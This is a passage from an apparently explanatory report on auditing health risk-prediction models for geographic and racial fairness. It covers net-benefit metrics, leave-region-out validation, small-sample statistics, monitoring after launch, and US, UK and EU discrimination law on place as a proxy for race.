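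This formula gives zero to any group in which nobody gets help, even though a lack of help does more harm where more people are ill. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues start from the value of four results: a for an ill person who gets help, b for a healthy person who gets it, c for an ill person who does not, and d for a healthy person who does not. At the threshold, helping and not helping are equally good, so (d − b) / (a − c) must equal t / (1 − t). Setting d to 1 and c to 0 gives:

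subgroup net benefit = 1 − π + λ × (TP − FP × t / (1 − t)) / N

Here π is the share of the group who have the event without help, and λ is the fraction of the harm that the help removes. A score of 1 means nobody bears any burden from the illness, and 0 means everyone has the event and nobody gets help. A population's score is the average of its groups' scores, weighted by group size.

In the invented audit, suppose t is 10% and the nurses prevent one in five events (λ = 0.2). Without the rurality code, the 600 rural places include 180 events and 420 false alarms. Weighting each false alarm by t/(1 − t) = 1/9 gives a net of 180 − 420/9 = 133.3. Dividing by 20,000 and multiplying by 0.2 gives 0.00133, which the formula adds to 1 − 0.06. The table gives the results per 10,000 people.

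| Policy | Urban | Rural | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No programme | 9,500.0 | 9,400.0 | 100.0 |
| Model without rurality | 9,521.1 | 9,413.3 | 107.8 |
| Model with rurality | 9,519.6 | 9,420.6 | 99.0 |

Both versions of the programme help rural and urban people. The version without rurality widens the existing health gap because it helps urban people more, while the version with rurality narrows the gap slightly.

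The result depends on λ. If long distances halve the effect of a nurse's help in rural areas (λ = 0.1), the model with rurality widens the gap to 109.3, even though it allocates programme places more evenly. The formula allows a different λ and t for each group, so an auditor should ask how well the programme works in remote areas instead of assuming one value for every group.

Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues tested the measure on volunteers aged 40 to 70 in UK Biobank, a research database. One example was a lung cancer screening model with a threshold of 1.5% and a λ of 0.20. Without screening, the score was 9,975 per 10,000 in the least deprived fifth of areas and 9,933 in the most deprived fifth. Screening raised these scores to 9,976 and 9,938, which narrowed the gap from 42 to 38. Including the Townsend deprivation score as an input made no meaningful difference.

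Inputs mattered more in the second example, a diabetes model. Leaving out ethnicity made the model underestimate the risk of Asian participants and lowered their score by 32 points (95% confidence interval 16 to 49).

They also considered a health system that could scan only 3% of people. Such a system must choose between maximising total benefit and using a lower threshold for the most deprived fifth to give them more of the benefit. Among the best compromises, the total varied by only 0.8 points per 10,000, while the score of the most deprived fifth varied by 4.2. A small overall loss could therefore help the most deprived areas considerably. By contrast, scanning a random 5% of people narrowed the gap slightly by making every group worse off.

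These volunteers were better off than the general population, with a median Townsend score of −2.14, so the size of the benefits may not generalize. Errors in the label also distort the measure. If remote patients' illnesses never enter the records, π will be too low for them and the gap will look smaller than it is.

### Leave out one region at a time

Most of the tests in the earlier cases split people at random. A leave-region-out test instead trains the model on every region except one and then tests it on that one. The auditor repeats this for each region r and reports:

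ratio for region r = observed events in r / events predicted in r by a model trained without r

The lowest and highest observed-to-predicted ratios matter more than the average. If five regions have ratios of 1.02, 0.97, 1.05, 0.99 and 1.40, the average of 1.09 looks tolerable, but the model badly underestimates risk in the fifth region.

Testing region by region is not enough if the model has already trained on those regions. *Comparison of Machine Learning Classifiers for Predicting Reported Antibiotic Treatment* used surveys from 64 low- and middle-income countries and reported accuracy for each country. The researchers point out that every country contributed training data, so their results do not show how the model would perform in a new country. Testing on regions left out of training can show this, and also how the software handles an unfamiliar region code.

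*Validation of a prediction model for postpartum hospital use in geographic contexts* tested an existing model in areas with more rural patients and found only slightly lower ranking accuracy for rural, Black, Hispanic and Medicaid patients. The researchers advise updating one shared model over time, because separate models for each group could fragment care further.

### Repeat the audit with other boundaries and codes

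An auditor should repeat the group comparisons with at least one other rurality code and one other size of area, because results can change with the boundaries (the modifiable areal unit problem). In the invented audit, the model without rurality caught 15% of rural events and 30% of urban events. Suppose a second code counts 6,000 of the rural people as urban because they commute to the city. They had 300 events, and the model caught 90 (30%). The other 14,000 rural people had 900 events, and the model caught 90 (10%). The gap between urban and rural people grows from 15 percentage points to 20 because the first code mixed commuters with people in remote places.

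*B-Fair* (Jafta, Fabris-Rotelli and colleagues, 2026) cites work showing that a developer can make a model look fair or unfair by choosing how to divide the map, without making it less accurate. The auditor should therefore choose the codes and areas before looking at the results, and publish the results for all of them.

### Spatial methods that do without fixed boundaries

B-Fair avoids boundaries by comparing pairs of people. It first removes from each person's relevant characteristics the part that location explains, and matches people who are similar in what remains. It also estimates a smooth map of the chance that a resident of each place belongs to a protected group. A pair counts against the system when the person from the place with the higher chance gets the worse outcome:

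score = sum of (similarity × difference in chance, for pairs that count against the system) / sum of similarity over all pairs

Suppose two people have a similarity of 0.8 and live where 70% and 20% of residents belong to the minority, a difference of 0.5. If only the first is refused help, the pair contributes 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40. A second pair, with a similarity of 0.5, gets equal treatment and contributes nothing. The score is the total contribution divided by the sum of the similarities, 0.40 / 1.3 = 0.31.

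The method is Bayesian, so it repeats the calculation for many plausible maps and gives a range of scores. Jafta and colleagues tested it on car insurance prices in Chicago, although their abstract describes the data as recidivism records. The prices were quotes for one standard safe driver in each ZIP code, and the only measure of risk was a state index of past claims. With a single best map, the score was 0.0037, just below the cut-off of 0.00372. Averaged over 500 maps, it was 0.0040, which they treat as firm evidence of unfairness. However, if the matched pairs stay the same, averaging over uncertain maps can only raise the score or leave it unchanged, so a valid comparison needs a cut-off calculated with the same averaging.

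Their follow-up, Jafta, Fabris-Rotelli and colleagues (2026), in *A fairness threshold is not a portable standard*, does calculate the cut-off that way. It sets out six steps:

1. The regulator declares who counts as comparable.
2. The regulator declares how much regional variation a fair system may show.
3. The auditor builds the maps without looking at the outcomes.
4. The auditor calculates the range of scores.
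5. The auditor compares the result with what a fair system would produce in the same population.
6. The auditor reports the verdict together with the declarations behind it.

The fifth step matters because even a fair system does not score zero. By chance, some people from minority areas will do worse than their matches, and how often this happens depends on the local geography. Jafta and colleagues simulated cities of 800 people, some with fair systems and some without. A cut-off borrowed from other cities wrongly flagged up to 21.0% of fair systems, while cut-offs calculated for each city wrongly flagged between 3.4% and 6.2%, close to the intended 5%.

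The second step, choosing how much regional variation to allow in a fair system, matters as much. When the auditor allowed only the variation explained by people's characteristics, the test wrongly flagged 15.9% of fair systems. This rate rose with more data, from 11.0% in cities of 400 people to 21.4% in cities of 1,600. Allowing too much variation hides real unfairness. Even with a reasonable setting, the version of the test that an auditor could use in practice detected only 22.4% of unfair systems, so finding no unfairness is weak evidence that a system is fair.

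Removing the part of a person's characteristics that location explains makes sense when auditing a credit score, but in health data it can hide real differences in risk, because polluted air and poor housing make people ill. An auditor who removed those effects would treat a sick person in a polluted district as comparable to a healthier person elsewhere. Jafta and colleagues acknowledge that they did not examine systems in which the legitimate differences follow geography. The audit score also leaves out rural disadvantage that is unrelated to where the protected group lives.

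A home address is a limited description of place, since a patient from Kenora may get most of her care in Winnipeg. Lettich, Nascimento and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Predictive Models for Fairness Based on Activity-Space Patterns*, look at all the places where a person regularly spends time. Their method uses movement data to find up to eight map squares where each person stops on the most days. It then groups people who have one or more squares in common and compares the proportion of favourable predictions inside and outside each group. To test whether the largest difference could be due to chance, it shuffles the predictions among people 999 times. It repeats this on 40 grids, with squares from 50 metres to 1 kilometre wide.

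One audit method was tested on 100,000 simulated people in a small part of Atlanta, with unfair predictions deliberately added. When 400 people received unfair predictions, the method detected a problem in 99.8% of the data sets and identified about 93% of those affected. But only about 19% of the people it identified were affected, so it is better at detecting that unfairness exists than at showing who was harmed.

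Population health records rarely contain movement data, and collecting it would threaten privacy. The method also doesn't use outcomes, so if a model correctly predicts more illness among people who work near a polluting factory, the method could flag the difference as unfair. An auditor would need calibration checks to tell accurate differences from unfair ones.

### Work with small rural samples

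Rural groups often have too few events for a firm conclusion, and crossing rurality with race makes them smaller still. An approximate 95% range for an observed-to-expected ratio is:

ratio × e^(±1.96 / √observed events)

If a model predicts 15 events in a region and 20 occur, the ratio of observed to predicted events is 1.33, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.86 to 2.07. The model may be predicting risk accurately in that region or seriously underestimating it. With 150 events predicted and 200 observed, the ratio is the same, but the interval is 1.16 to 1.53.

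An auditor can also calculate in advance which gaps the data could reveal. Roy and colleagues use this formula for the smallest gap in the share of events caught that a test would detect 80% of the time:

smallest detectable gap = 2.8 × √(2p(1 − p) / n)

Here n is the number of events in the smallest group, and p is a typical share of events caught, set at 0.30. The 1,200 rural events in the invented audit are enough to detect a gap of about 5 percentage points. If a minority group has 120 of those events, the smallest detectable gap is about 17 points, so the audit could easily miss a difference as large as the 15-point gap between urban and rural people.

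In the KAISEN simulations, only three of 15 traits had a gap larger than the smallest detectable gap calculated by the formula. Rurality had an average gap of 0.117 and a detectable gap of 0.21. The difference was still statistically significant in 11 of 16 diseases, on a more sensitive test than the formula assumes. Age had a gap of 0.113 and a detectable gap of 0.33, and never reached significance. Reporting "no significant difference by age" without the detectable gap would hide how unlikely the test was to find a difference.

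Pooling is the usual remedy. Combining several years increases the number of events, provided that codes and clinics did not change in between. Combining regions with similar travel times probably makes more sense than combining neighbours that share only a border. A statistical version pulls each region's ratio towards 1 by an amount that depends on its size:

pooled ratio = (observed events + k) / (expected events + k)

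A larger k shrinks the ratios more. With k = 30, the small region's ratio falls from 1.33 to 1.11, while the larger region's falls only to 1.28. Shrinkage protects against false alarms but also hides real problems in the smallest places, so the auditor should publish both the original and shrunken ratios.

A hospital that finds a problem with a model also needs enough data to fix it. Brown and colleagues studied a score for unplanned readmission or death within 30 days at three Tennessee hospitals, using records from 2021 to 2024. Under published guidelines, recalibrating the score with a simple correction, an intercept and a slope, required about 14,000 to 16,500 records at each hospital. The urban hospital had enough, with 42,303 on average, but the two rural hospitals had only 3,187 and 905.

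Combining all three hospitals' records helped the two rural hospitals little, because at least 88% of the records came from the urban hospital. Using only local records brought the rural scores closer to the truth on average but made the results more erratic. Copying local records at random until there were enough helped the larger rural hospital but not the smaller one. Copies add no new patients, so with 905 records they can make chance patterns look reliable.

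Brown and colleagues then used intensive care records from 2014 and 2015 to test synthetic data, which consist of computer-generated patients made to resemble real ones. The table shows their results for the smallest group of hospitals in two US regions. The error is the distance from perfect calibration, √(intercept² + (slope − 1)²), so lower is better.

| Data used for the correction | Error, South | Error, Northeast |
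| --- | --- | --- |
| Largest hospitals only | 0.20 | 0.98 |
| All hospitals combined | 0.16 | 0.60 |
| Local records | 0.77 | 0.50 |
| Copied local records | 0.78 | 0.52 |
| Synthetic patients, neural network (CTGAN) | 0.39 | 0.53 |
| Synthetic patients, simpler statistical method | 1.09 | 2.40 |

Brown and colleagues conclude that neural networks were the most effective way to generate data. In the South, though, the combined records beat the best synthetic data by a wide margin. In the Northeast, local records did slightly better than the neural network in the table, and a mixture of synthetic and copied records gave the best local correction. No method was best in every region, so a hospital should compare several on later patients before choosing one. The hospitals in this test were small but not necessarily rural, and Brown and colleagues could not analyse the effect of the hospitals'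 exact locations.

A hospital with very few records could also keep the slope from the larger network and estimate only the intercept. This corrects the overall level of predicted risk and needs less data, but it cannot fix scores that are too extreme.

### Keep checking after launch

Some failures appear in a model's inputs long before they appear in outcomes. Each month, the health system can count unmatched postcodes, unfamiliar region codes and the programme places offered to patients at each level of rurality. For a model that predicts illness five years ahead, these counts are the only early warning. The health system should repeat the whole audit whenever the census file is updated, boundaries change or the deprivation index is revised, even if the counts look normal.

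When outcomes arrive quickly, the system can also track the gap between groups. Roy and colleagues use a running total that grows only when the gap stays above its normal level:

total this month = the larger of 0 and (last month's total + this month's gap − normal gap − allowance)

Suppose the normal gap in the share of events caught is 0.02, the allowance is 0.005 and the alarm sounds when the running total reaches 0.15. If the gap rises to 0.075 and stays there, the total grows by 0.05 a month (0.075 − 0.02 − 0.005) and the alarm sounds in the third month.

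In simulations, the monitor at its middle alarm setting detected 40 of 48 planted changes, after about 3,000 patients on average. It also raised 27 false alarms. All of the false alarms were in one of the three simulated populations, and seven of the eight missed changes were in another, so an alarm level set with one population's data may be wrong for another. A province should set its alarm separately for the north and the south, and a region with few events may have to check every quarter instead of every month.

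A successful programme also distorts the data used to monitor the model. If nurses prevent one in five events among the 300 rural cases that the model caught, 60 events never happen. The model predicted 1,200 rural events and 1,140 occur, an observed-to-expected ratio of 0.95, so it appears to overestimate rural risk. Retraining on those records would lower the scores of the patients the nurses helped, and some of them would lose their places in the programme. To avoid this, the health system can record who received help and adjust for it, or offer places at random to patients close to the cut-off. Random offers would also show how well the programme works in each kind of area.

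## What the law says about place as a substitute for race

A model is not unlawful merely because an audit shows that its deprivation index carries information about race. Courts and regulators also ask whether anyone was worse off, why the hospital used the input and, in some countries, whether it had a fairer way to reach the same goal. US law on the hospital's reasons for using an input changed in July 2026.

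### Proxies that nobody chose

Proxy discrimination is traditionally deliberate. For example, a lender who wants to avoid Black borrowers refuses mortgages in certain ZIP codes without mentioning race. Prince and Schwarcz (2020), two American law professors, argue that a model can do the same without anyone intending it. They define the term more narrowly than most people do, counting a neutral practice that harms a protected group only if it is useful partly because it harms that group more.

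Suppose Black patients in a city have more strokes only because their blood pressure is higher. Inferring race would not improve the predictions of a model that already includes blood pressure. Now suppose the cause is worse treatment that the records do not show. Race then predicts strokes, and ZIP code becomes useful as a substitute for race. If the developer deletes ZIP code, the model may rely on a less obvious substitute, such as which clinic the patient attends.

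In slides for American insurance legislators, Prince (2020) called this result "inevitable" wherever the law removes a protected trait that is directly predictive. That conclusion depends on the trait still predicting the outcome after adjustment for the model's other inputs. Among the Pennsylvania drug users in the debate over PREVENT, race added little after such adjustment, so a model without race would have gained little from a substitute for it.

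Prince's possible remedies include collecting more data, making models more transparent, requiring a plausible causal link between input and outcome, and allowing only approved inputs. The Affordable Care Act, the 2010 US health insurance law, applies the last approach to premiums. Its short list of approved factors includes the area where the customer lives, so this approach does not necessarily exclude place.

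### Intent and effect in American law

American law distinguishes intentional discrimination from disparate impact, which occurs when a neutral rule burdens one group more than others without sufficient justification. A clinic that turns away patients from one district because most of them are Black discriminates intentionally. If a hospital offers that district fewer nurse calls because its model learned from the district's low past spending, it does not intend to discriminate, so only a disparate-impact rule would apply.

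Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans discrimination by race, color or national origin in federally funded programs. In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), the Supreme Court ruled that individuals cannot sue under Title VI over disparate impact, which left enforcement of disparate-impact rules to federal agencies. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to avoid using disparate-impact liability as far as possible. The Department of Justice (2025) removed it from its own Title VI regulations that December.

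The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which funds most American hospitals through Medicare and Medicaid, followed on 23 July 2026 by removing the disparate impact provisions from its Title VI regulations. HHS argued in its announcement that the old rule encouraged hospitals to balance patients by race to avoid investigation. It will still treat statistical disparities, alongside other evidence, as evidence of intent to discriminate. LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* (2026) reports that HHS also deleted a provision that let hospitals give special consideration to race to reach underserved groups.

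When the Justice Department acted, the National Health Law Program (NHeLP), an advocacy group, warned that discriminatory effects in health care would become harder to find and correct. The cost-predicting algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied supports this concern, because it created a gap between Black and White patients without anyone needing to intend it. Under a test of intent alone, the algorithm would probably not violate Title VI. Even knowing about the gap might not establish intent, because the Supreme Court held in *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979) that foreseeing a harmful effect is different from wanting it.

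A hospital can also face legal risk for using place to help a racial group. In July 2025 the attorney general warned recipients of federal money that choosing areas mainly for their racial make-up could be unlawful. A hospital that adds a deprivation index should therefore have health reasons for doing so, such as an observed underestimate of risk in poor districts, and record them.

### The 2024 rule on decision support tools

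Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination by race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programs. HHS issued its current regulations under that section in 2024, including 45 CFR 92.210, which covers "patient care decision support tools". These are any tools that support clinical decisions, from paper flowcharts to machine-learning models.

The regulations in *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (eCFR, 2024) apply to health programs that receive money from HHS, programs that HHS runs, and the insurance marketplaces, so they cover most hospitals, clinics and health insurers. Doctors using PREVENT or Maryland's monthly scores would usually fall under the provision. Medicare's risk score probably does not when it only sets payments, because the provision excludes administrative tools unrelated to clinical decisions. The Department of Veterans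 Affairs is separate from HHS, so its suicide model falls outside the HHS regulations, although the law itself also covers programs run by other federal agencies.

The provision has three parts:

- (a) A covered organization must not discriminate through its use of these tools.
- (b) It must make reasonable efforts to identify the tools whose inputs measure race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability.
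- (c) For each tool it identifies, it must make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination from using it.

ZIP codes, deprivation indices and rurality codes are not on the list of inputs. "National origin" covers the country or region a person or their ancestors came from, not their current address. In the explanation published with the rule, HHS (2024) states that section 1557 prohibits proxy discrimination in general. It says organizations need not identify every tool with an indirect measure of a protected trait, because there are too many, but should "exercise caution" with tools known to use such measures. In explaining this provision, HHS does not mention ZIP codes, but it does mention geography and asks whether it should extend the provision to tools that allocate spending on medical scans between regions.

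Part (b) will cover most models that use place, because nearly all of them also use age or sex. On a literal reading, part (c) then applies to the risk from the whole tool, including the risk that a deprivation index lowers the scores of Black patients. A composite index that counts an area's minority residents measures the neighborhood's racial makeup, and the rule does not specify whether that qualifies as measuring the patient's race.

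To decide what is reasonable, HHS looks at an organization's size and resources, whether it used the tool as the developer intended, what the developer disclosed, and whether it has a process for checking tools. A large hospital with an IT department has to do more than a village practice. HHS's *Ensuring Nondiscrimination Through the Use of Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Technologies* (2025), a letter to health organizations, suggests but does not require asking vendors for their inputs, keeping a register of tools, auditing them in real use and letting staff override a score. The letter's main example is an old kidney function equation that adjusted for race and delayed Black patients' referrals to specialists. A hospital could switch to the version without race.

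### Where the rule stands in December 2026

Parts (b) and (c) have applied since 1 May 2025. In October 2025, a federal court struck down the regulations' provisions on gender identity in a case brought by Tennessee, and HHS (2026) confirmed in June that the rest remained in force. Section 92.210 was still in the regulations on 16 July 2026, and HHS does not appear to have repealed it since.

The July change to Title VI makes part (a) less certain. LeadingAge notes that the change is limited to Title VI. But section 1557 defines its ban on race discrimination by reference to Title VI, so a hospital could argue that an unintended racial effect no longer violates either law. The duties to identify tools and reduce risk remain in the regulations, but HHS would have to decide how much risk an unintended effect represents.

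A hospital also needs to know which inputs a model uses. A separate HHS rule from 2024 requires makers of certified health-record software to let users see information about the decision tools they supply, including whether those tools use race, sex, age or data on social conditions. A deprivation index might count as data on social conditions. The rule does not cover models that a hospital builds for itself.

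In December 2025 HHS proposed removing this requirement, often called the "model card" rule, as part of a wider cut in software regulation. Landi (2026), in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*, reports that the final rule kept most of the proposal's aims but was much less sweeping. Most of the final rule, published on 28 October, takes effect on 27 December 2026 (HHS, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, 2026). If the final text removes the model cards, hospitals will have to obtain the list of inputs through their contracts with vendors.

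### The United Kingdom: effects count, and public bodies must check

In Great Britain, the Equality Act 2010 prohibits indirect discrimination, even when it is unintended. This occurs when an organization applies the same rule to everyone, the rule puts people who share a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage, and the organization cannot show that the rule is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. The Supreme Court ruled in *Essop v Home Office* (2017) that claimants need not prove why the rule disadvantages their group, so a patient would have to show the disadvantage but not explain how a postcode came to stand in for ethnicity. The hospital would then have to justify the rule, which would be difficult if a different label or threshold would have served its purpose as well.

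Public bodies, including NHS hospitals, also have a public-sector equality duty to give "due regard" to eliminating discrimination and advancing equality of opportunity when they make decisions. In 2020 the Court of Appeal found that South Wales Police had breached this duty by using facial recognition cameras without satisfying itself that the software was free of racial or sex bias. The court did not accept the manufacturer's wish to keep its training data secret as an excuse. It did not find that the software was biased. An NHS hospital that buys a risk model without checking its effects by ethnicity could lose a case in the same way.

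### The European Union: old discrimination law and new AI duties

A leading EU case on place and ethnicity comes from the Bulgarian town of Dupnitsa. The electricity company CHEZ put meters six or seven metres up poles in a mostly Roma district and under two metres up elsewhere. It said that residents of the district tampered with them. A shopkeeper there who was not Roma complained. In 2015 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that she could rely on the ban on ethnic discrimination because she suffered the same disadvantage as her Roma neighbors. It also ruled that the practice would be direct discrimination if the company had acted for reasons related to ethnicity, and otherwise indirect discrimination unless the company could justify it. Britain added a similar rule on who can claim to the Equality Act in January 2024. The directive behind the case also covers health care, so if a model gives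 everyone in a district a low score, all the residents could bring claims.

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires developers of high-risk systems to examine their data for biases that could affect people's health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take steps to prevent them. They must do this even if no one has complained. The data must also reflect the geographical setting where the system will be used, as far as its purpose requires. These duties could cover a model that fails rural patients, because they apply to biases that endanger health even if the patients share no protected characteristic.

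A health model can be high-risk under the EU AI Act either because it is a medical device that needs an outside safety assessment or because a public body uses it to decide who is eligible for health services. Traditional statistical scores may fall outside the Act, since the European Commission's 2025 guidelines exclude some uses of logistic regression from the definition of AI.

The duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026 for the eligibility systems and 2 August 2027 for medical devices. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. The delay needed approval from the European Parliament and the member states, so a hospital should check the current text of the Act. Systems already in use before the start date are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly, but under the original Act those intended for public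 authorities must comply by August 2030.

### Poverty and rural addresses are rarely protected

Neither poverty nor rural residence is a protected characteristic under section 1557, the Equality Act or the main EU equality directives. A model can therefore miss far more rural patients than urban ones without breaking these laws, as long as the gap does not also harm a protected group. A rural district may have older residents or a large Indigenous population, for example, and a complaint could then be based on age or race.

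There are exceptions:

- France has banned discrimination by place of residence since 2014 and by economic vulnerability since 2016. It allows measures that favour residents of particular areas to promote equal treatment.
- In Canada, Quebec protects "social condition" and Alberta protects "source of income". Ontario protects people who receive public assistance, but only in housing.
- Scotland and Wales require public bodies to consider how major decisions affect inequalities caused by socio-economic disadvantage. The British government promised in 2024 to extend this duty to England.
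- Northern Ireland's Rural Needs Act 2016 requires public authorities to consider rural needs when they design and deliver services.

The duties in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland require a public body to consider the effects of its decisions, but they do not guarantee a rural patient any particular result.

### One model in three places

Suppose a public hospital buys a model to choose which 500 of its 20,000 patients with diabetes will get weekly calls from a nurse. The inputs are age, sex, diagnoses, a deprivation index and a rurality code. The vendor trained the model to predict spending, so it gives low scores to patients from poor and rural areas, where past spending was low, even though they are as ill as the other patients.

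| Patients | Number | Offered calls | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ethnic minority | 4,000 | 60 | 1.5% |
| Everyone else | 16,000 | 440 | 2.75% |
| Rural | 5,000 | 50 | 1.0% |
| Urban | 15,000 | 450 | 3.0% |

The next table shows what the hospital would have to do about each gap. The EU column assumes the model is high-risk and the AI Act's duties are in effect.

| | United States | England | European Union |
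| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before using the model | Make reasonable efforts to identify it as a tool that uses age and sex | Consider its effects on protected groups, without relying on the vendor's word | Follow the vendor's instructions, assign trained staff to oversee it and, if it decides eligibility, assess its effect on fundamental rights |
| Gap for minority patients | Make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk; liability for an unintended effect is uncertain | Justify the gap as proportionate or remove it | Justify the gap or remove it under equality law; report serious risks to the vendor |
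| Gap for rural patients | No specific duty | Consider it under the NHS's general duties on health inequalities | Monitor it as a possible risk to health, and keep the inputs it controls relevant, including rurality codes |

The American hospital could meet its duty, for example, by asking nurses to review patients just below the cut-off or asking the vendor to retrain the model on a measure of illness. If the hospital learned of the gap and did nothing, HHS could find that it had not made reasonable efforts, and could treat the disparity as part of the evidence of intent. The English hospital would struggle to defend the model, because a label based on illness would be a better way to choose patients for the calls than spending. In the EU, the vendor would have had to check the training data for the bias before selling the model.

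Deleting the deprivation index would not resolve the issue in any of the three places, because the model would still predict spending. Retraining the model to predict illness would probably narrow both gaps, including the rural gap, which American law does not require the hospital to fix.
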